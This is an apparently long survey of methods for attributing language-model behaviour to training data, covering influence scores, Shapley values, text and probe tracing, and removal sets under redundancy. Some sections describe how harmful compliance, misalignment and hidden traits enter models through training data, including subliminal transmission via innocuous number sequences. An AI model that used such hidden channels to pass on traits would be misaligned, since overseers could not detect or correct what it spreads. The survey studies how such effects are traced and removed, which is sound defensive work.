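The order of training can matter as much as the choice of v. For example, suppose a model has one parameter w, which starts at 0, and trains on two identical examples in turn. The loss on each is (1 − w)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. Each update moves w by the step size, 0.8, times the gap 1 − w. The behaviour to be attributed is the total reduction in this loss.

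The first copy moves w from 0 to 0.8 and lowers the loss by 0.48, from 0.5 to 0.02. The remaining gap is only 0.2, so the second copy moves w by 0.16, to 0.96, and lowers the loss by another 0.0192. In this run the first copy produced 96 per cent of the total reduction. If the order were reversed, the other copy would get that share of the credit.

Retraining does not reveal the difference between the two copies. A model trained on either copy alone reaches 0.8, so each leave-one-out effect is 0.0192. The total reduction is 0.4992, and each copy's Shapley value is half of that, 0.2496. This is also the average of the reductions a copy produces when it comes first and when it comes second.

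The later copy is very close to a preempted cause. It could have moved w most of the way to 1, but the first copy had already done so. With a step size of 1 the preemption would be complete, because the first copy would bring w to exactly 1 and the second would change nothing. The replay test that follows from Halpern's modified definition supports this reading. If we remove the first copy and replay the second copy's original move of 0.16, w ends at 0.16 and the loss is 0.352 higher than in the real run. Removing the second copy raises the loss by only 0.0192.

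Real training takes much smaller steps. With a step size of 0.01, the first of two copies would get only 50.5 per cent of the credit. But with 1,000 copies, the first 100 would get 87 per cent. Preemption therefore matters most when a corpus repeats a lesson so often that the model finishes learning it well before the last repetition.

### Adding up the effect of each step

TracIn, a method from 2020, scores examples using the actual training run. Each time the model trains on an example, TracIn estimates the immediate change in test loss as the step size times the dot product of the training and test gradients. An example's score is the sum of these estimates over the run. In the two-copy run, the first copy scores 0.8 and the second 0.032. Both scores are too large because a linear estimate is inaccurate for such big steps, but the first copy still gets 96 per cent of the total.

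*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) grounds this kind of accounting in the Shapley axioms. Its method, In-Run Data Shapley, divides the loss reduction at each step among the examples in that step's batch, the group the model trains on together. The simpler version of the method is identical to the ideal form of TracIn. A more accurate version includes the curvature of the test loss and recovers exactly 0.48 and 0.0192 in the two-copy run.

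The axioms hold for a game defined on the real training run, not for one defined by retraining on each subset. The method computes the utility of a subset S by going back to each step of the real run, starting from the parameters the model had then, and applying only the gradients of the batch members in S. It then adds up the resulting loss reductions. The utility of the second copy alone is therefore 0.0192, although training a model on that copy alone would lower the loss by 0.48. The copies are not interchangeable in this game, so symmetry does not require equal scores. Efficiency holds because the scores add up to the loss reduction in the real run. A null player is an example that changed nothing at the steps where the model saw it, even if it would have been enough to cause the behaviour on its own.

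Wang and colleagues describe this utility as the change in loss if training used only S. That is misleading, because every step starts from parameters that the whole data set helped to produce. For most subsets S, training on S alone would not produce the calculated loss reduction. The scores are best read as a record of one training run, and they are a poor guide to what would happen without the early examples.

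The scores also depend on whether the copies share a batch. If they do, and training averages their gradients, w moves to 0.8 and each copy gets a score of 0.24. The curvature term divides credit among similar examples only within a batch. Copies in separate batches affect each other's scores only because the model's gradients shrink as it learns.

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, and found signs that an example's credit depends on when the model sees it. For a test passage about mathematics, the total value of general web pages was positive in the first few training steps, then negative, and later near zero. They suggest that general text teaches the basics of language early on. Later web pages could presumably have taught the same basics, so this may be preemption, but testing that would require another run with the data in a different order.

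In-Run Data Shapley needs the test outputs before training starts, but people usually discover harmful behaviour afterwards. An auditor can instead use checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during the run. However, the practical version of TracIn calculates every example's gradient at the same few checkpoints, so identical examples always get equal scores regardless of which came first.

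### Following a change to the end of training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) also follows one run, but it measures how the final behaviour would respond to a tiny change in one example's weight. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so that the same data always produce the same model. It then works backwards through every update to calculate this response exactly. This takes three to five times as much computation as training for each output explained.

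Changing the first copy also changes the second copy's effect. If the first copy moves w slightly less, it leaves a larger gap, and the second makes up most of the difference. MAGIC includes this response, so it gives both copies the same score, 0.0064. TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley leave it out, so only they score the later copy much like a preempted cause.

| Measure | Copy seen first | Copy seen second | Sum |
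|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.0192 | 0.0192 | 0.0384 |
| Shapley value from retraining | 0.2496 | 0.2496 | 0.4992 |
| TracIn | 0.8000 | 0.0320 | 0.8320 |
| In-Run Data Shapley, with curvature | 0.4800 | 0.0192 | 0.4992 |
| MAGIC | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.0128 |
| Removal with later updates replayed | 0.3520 | 0.0192 | 0.3712 |

MAGIC accurately predicts the effect of removing a small random part of the training data. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 per cent, the rank correlation between predicted and true test losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B. The correlation was lower when they removed 20 per cent.

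The method could still fail when examples are redundant. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single calculation predicts the effect of removing any subset by summing individual scores. For the two copies, the sum is 0.0128, but removing both raises the loss by 0.4992. Tests with random deletions would rarely expose this error. If a text appears five times in a large corpus, a random 1 per cent deletion removes all five copies about once in ten billion tries.

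### Tests on longer runs

Two studies from 2026 tested how well such methods predict real changes. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined a method related to MAGIC that estimates the effect of leaving out an example by carrying that effect forward to the end of the run. They removed an example from one training step, repeated the rest of the run with the same batches, and compared the true change in test loss with the method's estimate.

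The largest avoidable error came from assuming the wrong update rule. In existing formulas, each update is the gradient times the step size, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which also carries over momentum from earlier steps and scales each parameter's update separately. For GPT-2 with a medium step size, using the correct rule raised the rank correlation from 0.43 to 0.83. The corrected method did worse on Llama 3.2-1B, a larger language model, where the correlation was 0.67 with the smallest step size and 0.28 with the largest.

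The remaining error grew with the step size and with the number of steps left in the run. Estimates for the last few steps ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly. This makes preemption harder to study, because the examples most likely to preempt others come early in the run, when the estimates are least accurate.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and the other half presented sums in four formats, such as worked examples and short computer programs. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, MAGIC's calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to store, and 44.7 per cent of the scores were unusable. Capping the numbers fixed this, but the scores then correlated only weakly with the results of retraining, at about 0.2. Over 100-step stretches of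 a larger model's training, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99.

These results are compatible with Ilyas and Engstrom's warning that MAGIC works only when small changes in the data have smooth effects on training. To address this, they suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the resulting model as the starting point. The scores then don't measure the influence of the data used in those first steps.

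Lee and colleagues also compared the scores of the same blocks of text across runs. When the runs differed in random seed, batch size or update rule, the correlation between their rankings was never above 0.09. A report that names individual blocks may therefore be correct about one run but useless for predicting the next. Patterns in format were more consistent. In every comparison, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were more common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks than in the corpus as a whole.

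### The spread of outcomes over many runs

If the result of training varies by chance, an investigator can ask how the data affects the whole distribution of results. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proposes comparing the distribution of a behaviour over many runs on the full data with its distribution over runs that leave out one example. The comparison can use the average, the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match the other.

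These measures can rank different examples first. In a small curve-fitting task, removing one training point changed the average prediction most. Removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, and the Wasserstein distance ranked that point first. The difference could be important for a harmful behaviour, because an average rate of 45 per cent might mean that every model misbehaves in 45 per cent of its answers, or that half of the models misbehave in 90 per cent of theirs and the rest never do.

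When training is random, a redundant example can still affect the model's behaviour. Suppose that each of ten copies has an independent 50 per cent chance of teaching the model a behaviour, and one success is enough. With all ten copies, 99.90 per cent of runs produce the behaviour, and with nine, 99.80 per cent do. Each copy therefore makes the behaviour slightly more reliable. This weakens Mellor's argument against counting each rock as a cause, which relied on the window's chance of breaking already being 1.

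To detect such a difference at twice its standard error, an investigator would need about 12,000 training runs with the full data and as many without the copy. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* points out more generally that the leave-one-out effect of a single example may be real but too small to distinguish from the noise. An influence score that disagrees with one retrained model may still be a good estimate of the average change.

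The same work also gives a new reason to use influence functions. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the kind of derivative that MAGIC calculates approaches the influence function as training continues, except for parameter changes in directions where the loss is flat. An investigator can therefore approximate the new distribution by training several models and shifting each one by its influence score. For a large redundant group, though, each shift is still a sum of individual effects.

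### Whether one ranking can fit every run

A theorem about input features helps to explain why individual rankings change between runs. Features are the variables a model uses to make a prediction, such as income and debt in a model that assesses loans. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads consider features that are strongly correlated, so that a model can rely on either. They prove that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

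- It is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the importance scores of each trained model.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

To prove this, suppose one trained model relies more on income and another relies more on debt. A complete ranking must put one feature first, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable contradicts one of the models. The harder step is showing that such reversals occur, which Caraker and colleagues derive from symmetry. If a training procedure treats two features alike but individual models rarely rely on them equally, each feature will come first in some models.

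Applying the theorem to training examples requires two examples that swap ranks between runs on the same data. If a method sometimes scores exact copies differently, random shuffling makes each copy rank higher in some runs, because every order of the examples is as likely as the same order with the copies swapped. TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley do this in the two-copy example, so the theorem applies to them. It does not apply to the leave-one-out effect or MAGIC there, because they give the copies equal scores in every run, and a faithful ranking may put tied examples in any order.

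Differently worded texts do not have this symmetry, since one may be more effective than the other in every run. Showing a reversal would require training the model repeatedly. The near-zero correlations that Lee and colleagues found imply that many pairs of blocks changed places, and a single pair is enough for the contradiction. But they did not check whether those blocks taught the same thing, so something other than redundancy may have caused the reversals.

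Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many models and reporting ties, which gives up completeness. Two copies of a training example then get equal shares, as they do under the Shapley value. An auditor who wants to know which copy a particular model learned from still needs a record of their order in that model's training run.

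## Tracing outputs by matching text or internal representations

Influence scores and Shapley values estimate how a training example affects a model. Tracing methods instead search for training examples that resemble an output, either in wording or in the model's internal representation. They need no retraining and can find a matching document however many redundant copies of it exist. But resemblance does not show that the document affected the model.

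### Searching for the exact words

The most literal approach is to search the training data for word-for-word matches. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for responses from the Allen Institute's open models, searching everything the model trained on. It works in five steps.

1. It finds the longest passages in the response that also appear in the training data, without crossing sentence boundaries.
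2. It keeps the passages least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage. If there are more, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping passages, and merges excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the user's prompt and the response.

The user sees the response with the matching passages highlighted, next to the documents that contain them. The search is fast because the developers sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the program can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 4.5 seconds per response.

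In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace displayed ten documents containing the same words. It displays at most ten, so there may be more. The model could have learned the date from any of them, or from pages that word it differently. Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the retrieved documents as having a causal effect on the output.

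In the threshold case, where any k of n examples are enough for the behaviour, this kind of search can reveal n if the examples share their wording, but not k. For example, it returns the same ten documents whether one would have been enough or all ten were needed.

The search also misses copies with small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source first, on a 100-point scale. Each renamed variable breaks the match into shorter pieces, which many unrelated documents also contain.

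### Searching by keyword or meaning

Keyword search and embedding search both rank documents by how well they match a query, and both can find documents that are somewhat reworded. The standard keyword formula, BM25, scores each document by the query words it contains, with more weight on words that few documents use. Embedding search can handle more rewording. It uses a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and scores each document by how similar its list is to the query's.

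Adding a copy of a document barely changes the original's score, whether the method matches text or internal representations. In the redundancy experiment by Yu and colleagues, BM25, a keyword search method, still found most of the true sources even when each fact had 50 documents. However, the invented facts contained distinctive words that appeared in both the questions and the documents, which made the sources unusually easy to find.

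### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether the documents that state a fact are also the ones that most affect a model's answer. They pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and chose 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located. They compared their own method, TrackStar, with BM25 and an embedding model called Gecko. TrackStar compares the gradients of a training text and a query, and is closely related to influence functions.

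They first searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia, where each fact was stated in 2.5 sentences on average, and then searched all of C4. The table gives three measures for each search. The first, mean reciprocal rank, is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first document that states the fact, so a perfect score is 1. The second is the share of facts for which such a document ranked in the top ten. For the third, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved document and recorded by how many percentage points the probability of the correct answer rose.

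| Searched | Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Found in top ten | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | 0.41 |
| Wikipedia | Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | 0.31 |
| Wikipedia | TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90 |
| C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| C4 | Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

The text searches were much better at finding documents that state the fact, but TrackStar's documents raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much as the text searches' documents did. Even the Wikipedia sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52 points.

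Many of TrackStar's top results supported an educated guess about a fact without stating it. When the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top result was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on associations between names and nationalities when it hasn't learned about the person. For larger models trained on more text, TrackStar's top results stated the fact more often.

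These results show that stating a fact is different from changing the model's answer. The documents stating the fact may still have played a large part in training, because the third measure is the effect of one more document on a model that may already know the fact. In the earlier example with two identical copies, the first copy lowered the loss by 0.48, but a third would lower it by only 0.0008. A similar effect may explain why TrackStar found fewer relevant documents for facts that appear at least 10,000 times in C4. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learned these facts early and that their gradients had shrunk by the end of training.

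### Matching inside the model

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The simplest internal method compares the activations for an output with those for each training document. Yu and colleagues found that this method performed poorly at every level of redundancy. Other methods look for a direction in the activations, often called a probe, that distinguishes responses with some trait from responses without it. They then measure how far each training example's activations point in that direction.

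*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire, applies this to a problem that arose by accident. OLMo 2 7B's developers had trained it on 378,000 prompts, each with an accepted and a rejected response, to make it favour responses like the accepted ones. Afterwards the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, provided they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit.

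To build the probe, Xiao and Aranguri took 150 such prompts and ran each one's old refusal and new compliant response through the earlier version of the model. They subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the compliant response, then averaged the differences over all the prompts. They computed a similar difference for every training pair, accepted minus rejected, and ranked the pairs by their cosine similarity to the probe. The subtraction separates pairs on the same topic that reward opposite behaviour, whereas a keyword search would return both kinds. Pairs that rewarded compliance with crude or explicit requests scored as high as 0.59, and pairs that rewarded refusing such requests scored as low as −0.63.

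They then tested the ranking by retraining. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8 per cent of the data, cut the rate of harmful responses by 63 per cent. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78 per cent. The responses in the data came from twenty other language models, and removing the data from the worst four cut the rate by 84 per cent. The probe beat a gradient-based method and a language model that judged toxicity, at about a tenth of the cost, although both did better when only the smallest number of pairs was removed. More than a third of the behaviour remained after the top 30,000 pairs were removed, and the ranking can't show whether the remaining pairs also taught it but were harder to detect.

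Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, adapt influence functions by replacing the loss on a particular answer with the activation along a chosen direction, such as one for "evil". The score then estimates how a training example affects the model's internal representation of that trait, so it should depend less on the wording of one answer.

Kowal and colleagues also derive versions that need less compute by dropping parts of the calculation. Projection Difference measures how much further along the direction a training response lies than the response the model would have written. Vector Filter drops this comparison and measures only how far along the direction the training response lies. It was about 20 times as fast as Concept Influence, taking 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of 1,170 seconds. But it can give a high score to text that the model would have written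 anyway, and training on such text would teach the model little.

They tested the methods on four data sets that were half benign and half harmful: strange opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to maths problems. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, fine-tuned a fresh model on the rest, and had a language model grade the fine-tuned model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. In the main experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four data sets. Vector Filter did well when the training data resembled the test questions but sometimes failed completely on the faulty maths solutions.

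They also trained models on the highest-scoring examples alone, which tests whether those examples are sufficient to cause the behaviour rather than whether they are needed. Training on the full insecure-code data set gave an evil score of about 1, and training on the selected examples gave scores around ten times as high.

Fine-tuning on a set of human-written conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5 per cent of conversations that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8. Most of the data was therefore redundant for following instructions.

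Scoring by direction can also bring together redundant examples that share no wording. Kowal and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features that people can often interpret, to group training examples by the features they activated. For one violent answer about revenge, ordinary influence functions gave the highest totals to groups about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence picked out groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime, and removing its top groups reduced the trait more. However, a group's total is still a sum of separate influence scores, so it has the same error under redundancy as any such sum.

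### When removing the closest matches changes nothing

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied broader habits, such as using bold type or presenting both sides of an argument. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and ranked the examples using probes, other comparisons of activations, a language model judge, and EK-FAC. For most of the seven habits, removing the top-ranked 10 per cent had no more effect than removing a random 10 per cent, with refusing harmful requests the clear exception.

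One of the model's habits was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2 per cent of the documents contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing 10 per cent of the data did not make the model say it less often. The methods can work, however. When Rosser and Lee mixed harmful financial advice with an equal amount of benign text, the judge found nearly all of the harmful half, and removing what it found ended the misalignment.

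Redundancy is a likely explanation. Fine-tuning only on coding problems also produced most of the habits, although some were weaker. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned to act as an assistant earlier in training, and that almost any set of sample answers brings out that assistant's whole character. If so, many sets of examples that look nothing like the behaviour can each produce it, and removing only the examples that resemble it leaves those sets in place.

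### Subliminal learning

Tracing is hardest when a trait passes through data with no visible relation to it, which Alex Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment, in which a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on those numbers, a "student" copy of the same model chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, although searching the training data for "owl" would find nothing. Broad misalignment also passed through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

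Gisler and colleagues showed that ordinary sentences can transmit a trait too. Their teacher model paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a dolphin-loving teacher preferred dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral one. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles and weak or uncertain for three other animals. The preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points when the sentences insulted them. A text search for dolphins would find those sentences, but an investigator who read them would probably conclude they discouraged the preference.

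Matching on activations may not help either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's average activations on ordinary number sequences and on sequences that carried a teacher model's preference for an animal. The difference showed no sign of the animal. The gradients contained some signal when the researchers had created the preference by altering the teacher's activations, but not when they had used a prompt.

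Influence functions sometimes work where matching fails. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) scored number sequences for three models and three animals per model. They trained students on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tenths and compared how often each student named the animal. When they used EK-FAC to score individual tokens, the difference between the two students was 0.25 to 1.30 times the effect of fine-tuning on all the data. Scores for whole sequences were less reliable, and in three of the nine cases the difference was indistinguishable from zero. They found no consistent explanation for why the method worked only in some cases.

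A simpler test, which picks out "divergence tokens", usually did better. These are the few places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. For Qwen2.5-3B and a preference for dogs, they made up about 10 per cent of the tokens, and training on the 10 per cent of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest had the same effect as training on all of them. But finding divergence tokens requires other teachers for comparison, and an auditor who doesn't know what trait to look for is unlikely to have them.

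It is still unclear how often subliminal learning happens outside such experiments. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the instructions used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when given no instructions. This makes the effect look fragile, although the evidence comes mostly from harmless preferences in a few small open models.

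Developers may be able to block such a trait using a method that does not identify the training examples responsible. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) finds a direction in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's parameters, and removing that direction reduces the trait without harming the model's performance on its task.

### How far the methods agree

If different methods identified the same examples as important, an investigator could replace a method that needs a lot of compute with one that needs less. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods based on gradients, internal states, embeddings or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five data sets and scored 1,000 documents for each of the resulting 35 models.

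One of their tests measures how often one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only between methods that use the same kind of information. Across different kinds, it exceeded 65 per cent only between word overlap and embeddings. The overall rankings from gradients and from embeddings were almost uncorrelated. These patterns changed little across models.

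Even the higher accuracies may overstate the agreement. The test fits a separate weight for each output, and the weight can be negative, so a method that exactly reversed another's ranking would count as predicting it perfectly. This could help explain why some gradient-based methods predicted each other's choices well although their overall rankings were almost uncorrelated.

Schoenegger and Roth read examples and found that keyword search often matched documents because they shared a prompt template. Methods based on gradients or internal states grouped documents by the kind of response, for instance putting refusals together with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff. The comparison doesn't show which method is right, since they did not remove documents and retrain. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

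### What tracing methods claim

A text search shows only that certain documents contain certain words or have a similar meaning, and Vector Filter shows only that a training response lies in a certain direction. Concept Influence estimates a causal effect, but only the narrow kind that any influence score estimates, in this case on the activation along the direction. This does not establish whether the model's answers would also change, which Kowal and colleagues and Goodfire determined by retraining.

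None of these methods is derived from the Shapley axioms, and text search violates most of them. Exact copies get equal scores, as symmetry requires, but two differently worded documents can get very different scores even if they have the same effect on the model. Text search violates efficiency because there is no fixed total to divide, so each additional copy of a document adds to the sum of the scores. It also violates the null player axiom, since a document that had no effect on the model gets a high score if it contains the right words. Conversely, it misses the number sequences in subliminal learning, which cause the model's preference but match nothing in its answer.

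Matches are best treated as candidate causes, and an investigator has to retrain the model to find out whether they were necessary or sufficient for the behaviour.

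## Attributing a behaviour to sets of examples

Retraining can test a set of examples as easily as a single one. An investigator can train a model on the set without the other candidates to see whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, or remove the set to see whether the behaviour ends. Instead of giving each example a score, an attribution could therefore list the sets that are sufficient for the behaviour and the sets whose removal ends it. Unlike single scores, these lists show which examples can replace one another. But there may be a huge number of sets, and finding even one such set can be hard.

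### How sufficient sets and removal sets are related

In the earlier case where example 3 is enough alone and examples 1 and 2 are enough together, the minimal sufficient sets are {3} and {1, 2}. Ending the behaviour requires removing at least one example from each set, so the minimal removal sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

The same reasoning works for any number of examples, provided that adding examples never undoes the behaviour. After a removal, the behaviour persists only if the remaining examples include a whole sufficient set. So a removal set is any set that shares at least one example with every minimal sufficient set, and it is minimal if putting back any of its members would restore the behaviour. The minimal sufficient sets can be found from the minimal removal sets in the same way. For example, if the minimal removal sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, the minimal sets that share an example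 with both are {3} and {1, 2}, which are the minimal sufficient sets. A complete list of either kind is therefore enough to work out the other without training another model.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, prove this relation for multi-agent systems in which language models command robots and other machines, where the aim is to establish which commands caused an accident. If extra commands can never prevent the accident, the minimal causes under Halpern's modified definition are exactly the minimal removal sets. Du and Chen also prove that a command belongs to one of these causes if and only if it belongs to some minimal sufficient set, which is the NESS test.

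The proof doesn't depend on what the causes are, so it also applies to training examples. Each member of a minimal removal set must be the only one that breaks up some sufficient set, since otherwise we wouldn't need to remove it. It therefore belongs to that sufficient set. For the other direction, we start with any example in a minimal sufficient set. From every other minimal sufficient set, we add one member that lies outside the first set. Removing the resulting collection breaks up every sufficient set, but only the original example belongs to the first one, so it must stay when we reduce the collection to a minimal removal set.

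The relation can fail if some examples suppress the behaviour. Suppose example 1 produces a behaviour unless example 2, a sample refusal, is also present, while example 3 produces it regardless. Removing example 3 is enough to stop the behaviour, because example 2 then suppresses the effect of example 1. But the minimal sufficient sets are {1} and {3}, so the relation wrongly implies that both examples must be removed. Removing example 2 as well as example 3 would bring the behaviour back. Real data can contain suppressing examples. In the experiment on bad career advice, removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised the misalignment rate, so some of the advice was apparently reducing it.

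### The number of sets under redundancy

The threshold case with n = 10 and k = 5 has 252 minimal sufficient sets and 210 minimal removal sets, and none of them is a better explanation than the others. Someone who sees only one of these sets may wrongly conclude that the examples outside it did not contribute to the behaviour.

It is much shorter to say that any five of the ten examples are enough to cause the behaviour and that six must be removed to end it. These two numbers also distinguish cases that the Shapley value does not, because each example's Shapley value is one tenth in every row of this table.

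| Examples needed (k) | Size of minimal sufficient sets | Number of them | Size of minimal removal sets | Number of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 252 | 6 | 210 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The short description works only because the examples are interchangeable. If they differ in strength, an exact account may need the full list, and compiling it quickly becomes impractical. Du and Chen's program, which searches all combinations of possible causes, took 0.92 seconds per query with 8 candidates and 62.1 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each extra candidate. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 47 days, with none of that time spent training models.

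### Searching for the most influential set

Most algorithms therefore look for one set that has a large effect. Hu and colleagues study how to find the set, up to a given size, whose removal changes the behaviour most, which they call most influential subset selection. The simplest approach, greedy selection by a static score, scores every example once and selects those with the highest scores.

Choosing a set of examples by ranking their individual scores can fail in linear regression, even if every score is the exact leave-one-out effect. Copies rank too low because removing one has a small effect, while removing all of them has a large effect. Effects can also cancel. Removing either of two examples may raise a prediction, while removing both raises it less than removing just one. A ranking based on separate removals puts both examples near the top and doesn't show that their effects interfere.

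An adaptive version removes the top example, refits the model, rescores the remaining examples, and repeats. After the first removal, the new scores measure what removing each remaining example would add. Hu and colleagues prove that this finds the best pair in their cancellation case, as long as the most influential single example belongs to that pair. They also tested it on predicting the strength of concrete, classifying waveforms, and recognising handwritten digits with a small neural network. At every set size, the adaptive search found sets with a larger average effect than the static search did.

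Redundancy can still make the adaptive search choose the wrong example at the first step. In the regression example, five copies together hold a prediction at 0.95, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 0.012, 0.019, 0.036, 0.092 and finally 0.792. Suppose five unrelated examples would each lower the prediction by 0.03, whatever else is removed. With a limit of five removals, the adaptive search always picks an unrelated example, because removing a first copy would lower the prediction by only 0.012. Its five removals lower the prediction by 0.15 in total, whereas removing the five copies would have lowered it by 0.95. Hu and colleagues prove that the search can fail in this way when the data contain clusters of copies.

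The threshold case is even harder because every leave-one-out effect is zero. The first choice is therefore a guess, and rescoring gives zeros again until only five of the ten examples are left. If the corpus also contains a million irrelevant examples, their scores are zero too, so the scores cannot guide the search. Methods that account for pairs of examples help only if the pairs have a visible effect.

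Whether a search should favour similar examples depends on what the set is for. Heo and colleagues criticise top-scoring selections for containing many similar examples, which is a fault when choosing training data. But a set of examples to remove has to include enough of those that can substitute for one another.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* defines two measures for a set of training examples. Information loss is the increase in uncertainty about a prediction when the set is removed, and information gain is the decrease when the model trains on that set alone. Suppose the data are ten copies of a noisy measurement whose noise has the same variance as the initial uncertainty. Removing one copy loses 0.048 nats (a unit of information), while training on one copy alone gains 0.347 nats.

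The paper's practical method uses information gain because calculating the loss involves nearly the whole data set. The paper justifies this by proving that the two measures agree when the noise is very large. But with that much noise, the copies are hardly redundant, since each adds almost as much information as the one before. With less noise, the method assigns little value to a near-copy of an example it has already chosen. This is a good way to find a varied sufficient set, but the copies it leaves out could sustain the behaviour after the chosen examples are removed.

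### How many examples must go to flip a prediction

An investigator can also fix the outcome and look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal produces it, rather than fixing the size of the set. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) do this for models that sort texts into two classes in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*. They suggest that people could use such sets to contest a decision. In one case, a model graded a student's essay about a brave cyclist below an A. Removing a single training essay, about the mood of a memoir, would have changed the grade, so the student could argue that the memoir essay was irrelevant.

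The first algorithm sorts the training examples by influence score and adds up the scores until removing the examples counted so far should flip the prediction. The second takes the resulting set, estimates what the model would be like without it, rescores its members and looks for a smaller set among them. On movie reviews represented as simple word counts, the second algorithm reduced the average set size from 247 examples to 151.

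The success rate varied by type of text. On movie reviews, the second algorithm proposed a set for 78 per cent of test texts, and removing the set flipped essentially all of those predictions. On tweets, using inputs from the language model BERT, it proposed a set for 90 per cent, but only 68 per cent of all the predictions flipped after retraining. On essays, it proposed a set for only about one text in ten.

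A removal set can exist even if the search fails to find one. If someone removed every training essay graded below an A, the model would see only As and would surely predict an A. The algorithm can miss such a large redundant group because it adds up the influence scores of individual essays. These results also come from logistic regression, for which influence scores work unusually well. Yang and colleagues warn that several sets might flip the same prediction, and that the set might depend on the random seed in models trained with randomness. A student who contests one set may therefore be told that another set supports the same grade.

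### Datamodels

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) train many models on random subsets of the data instead of removing examples from the full set. For each model, they record the output they want to explain. They then fit a linear formula that predicts this output from which examples were in the subset. Each example gets a weight, and the prediction is a constant plus the weights of the examples present. A penalty on the weights pushes most of them to zero.

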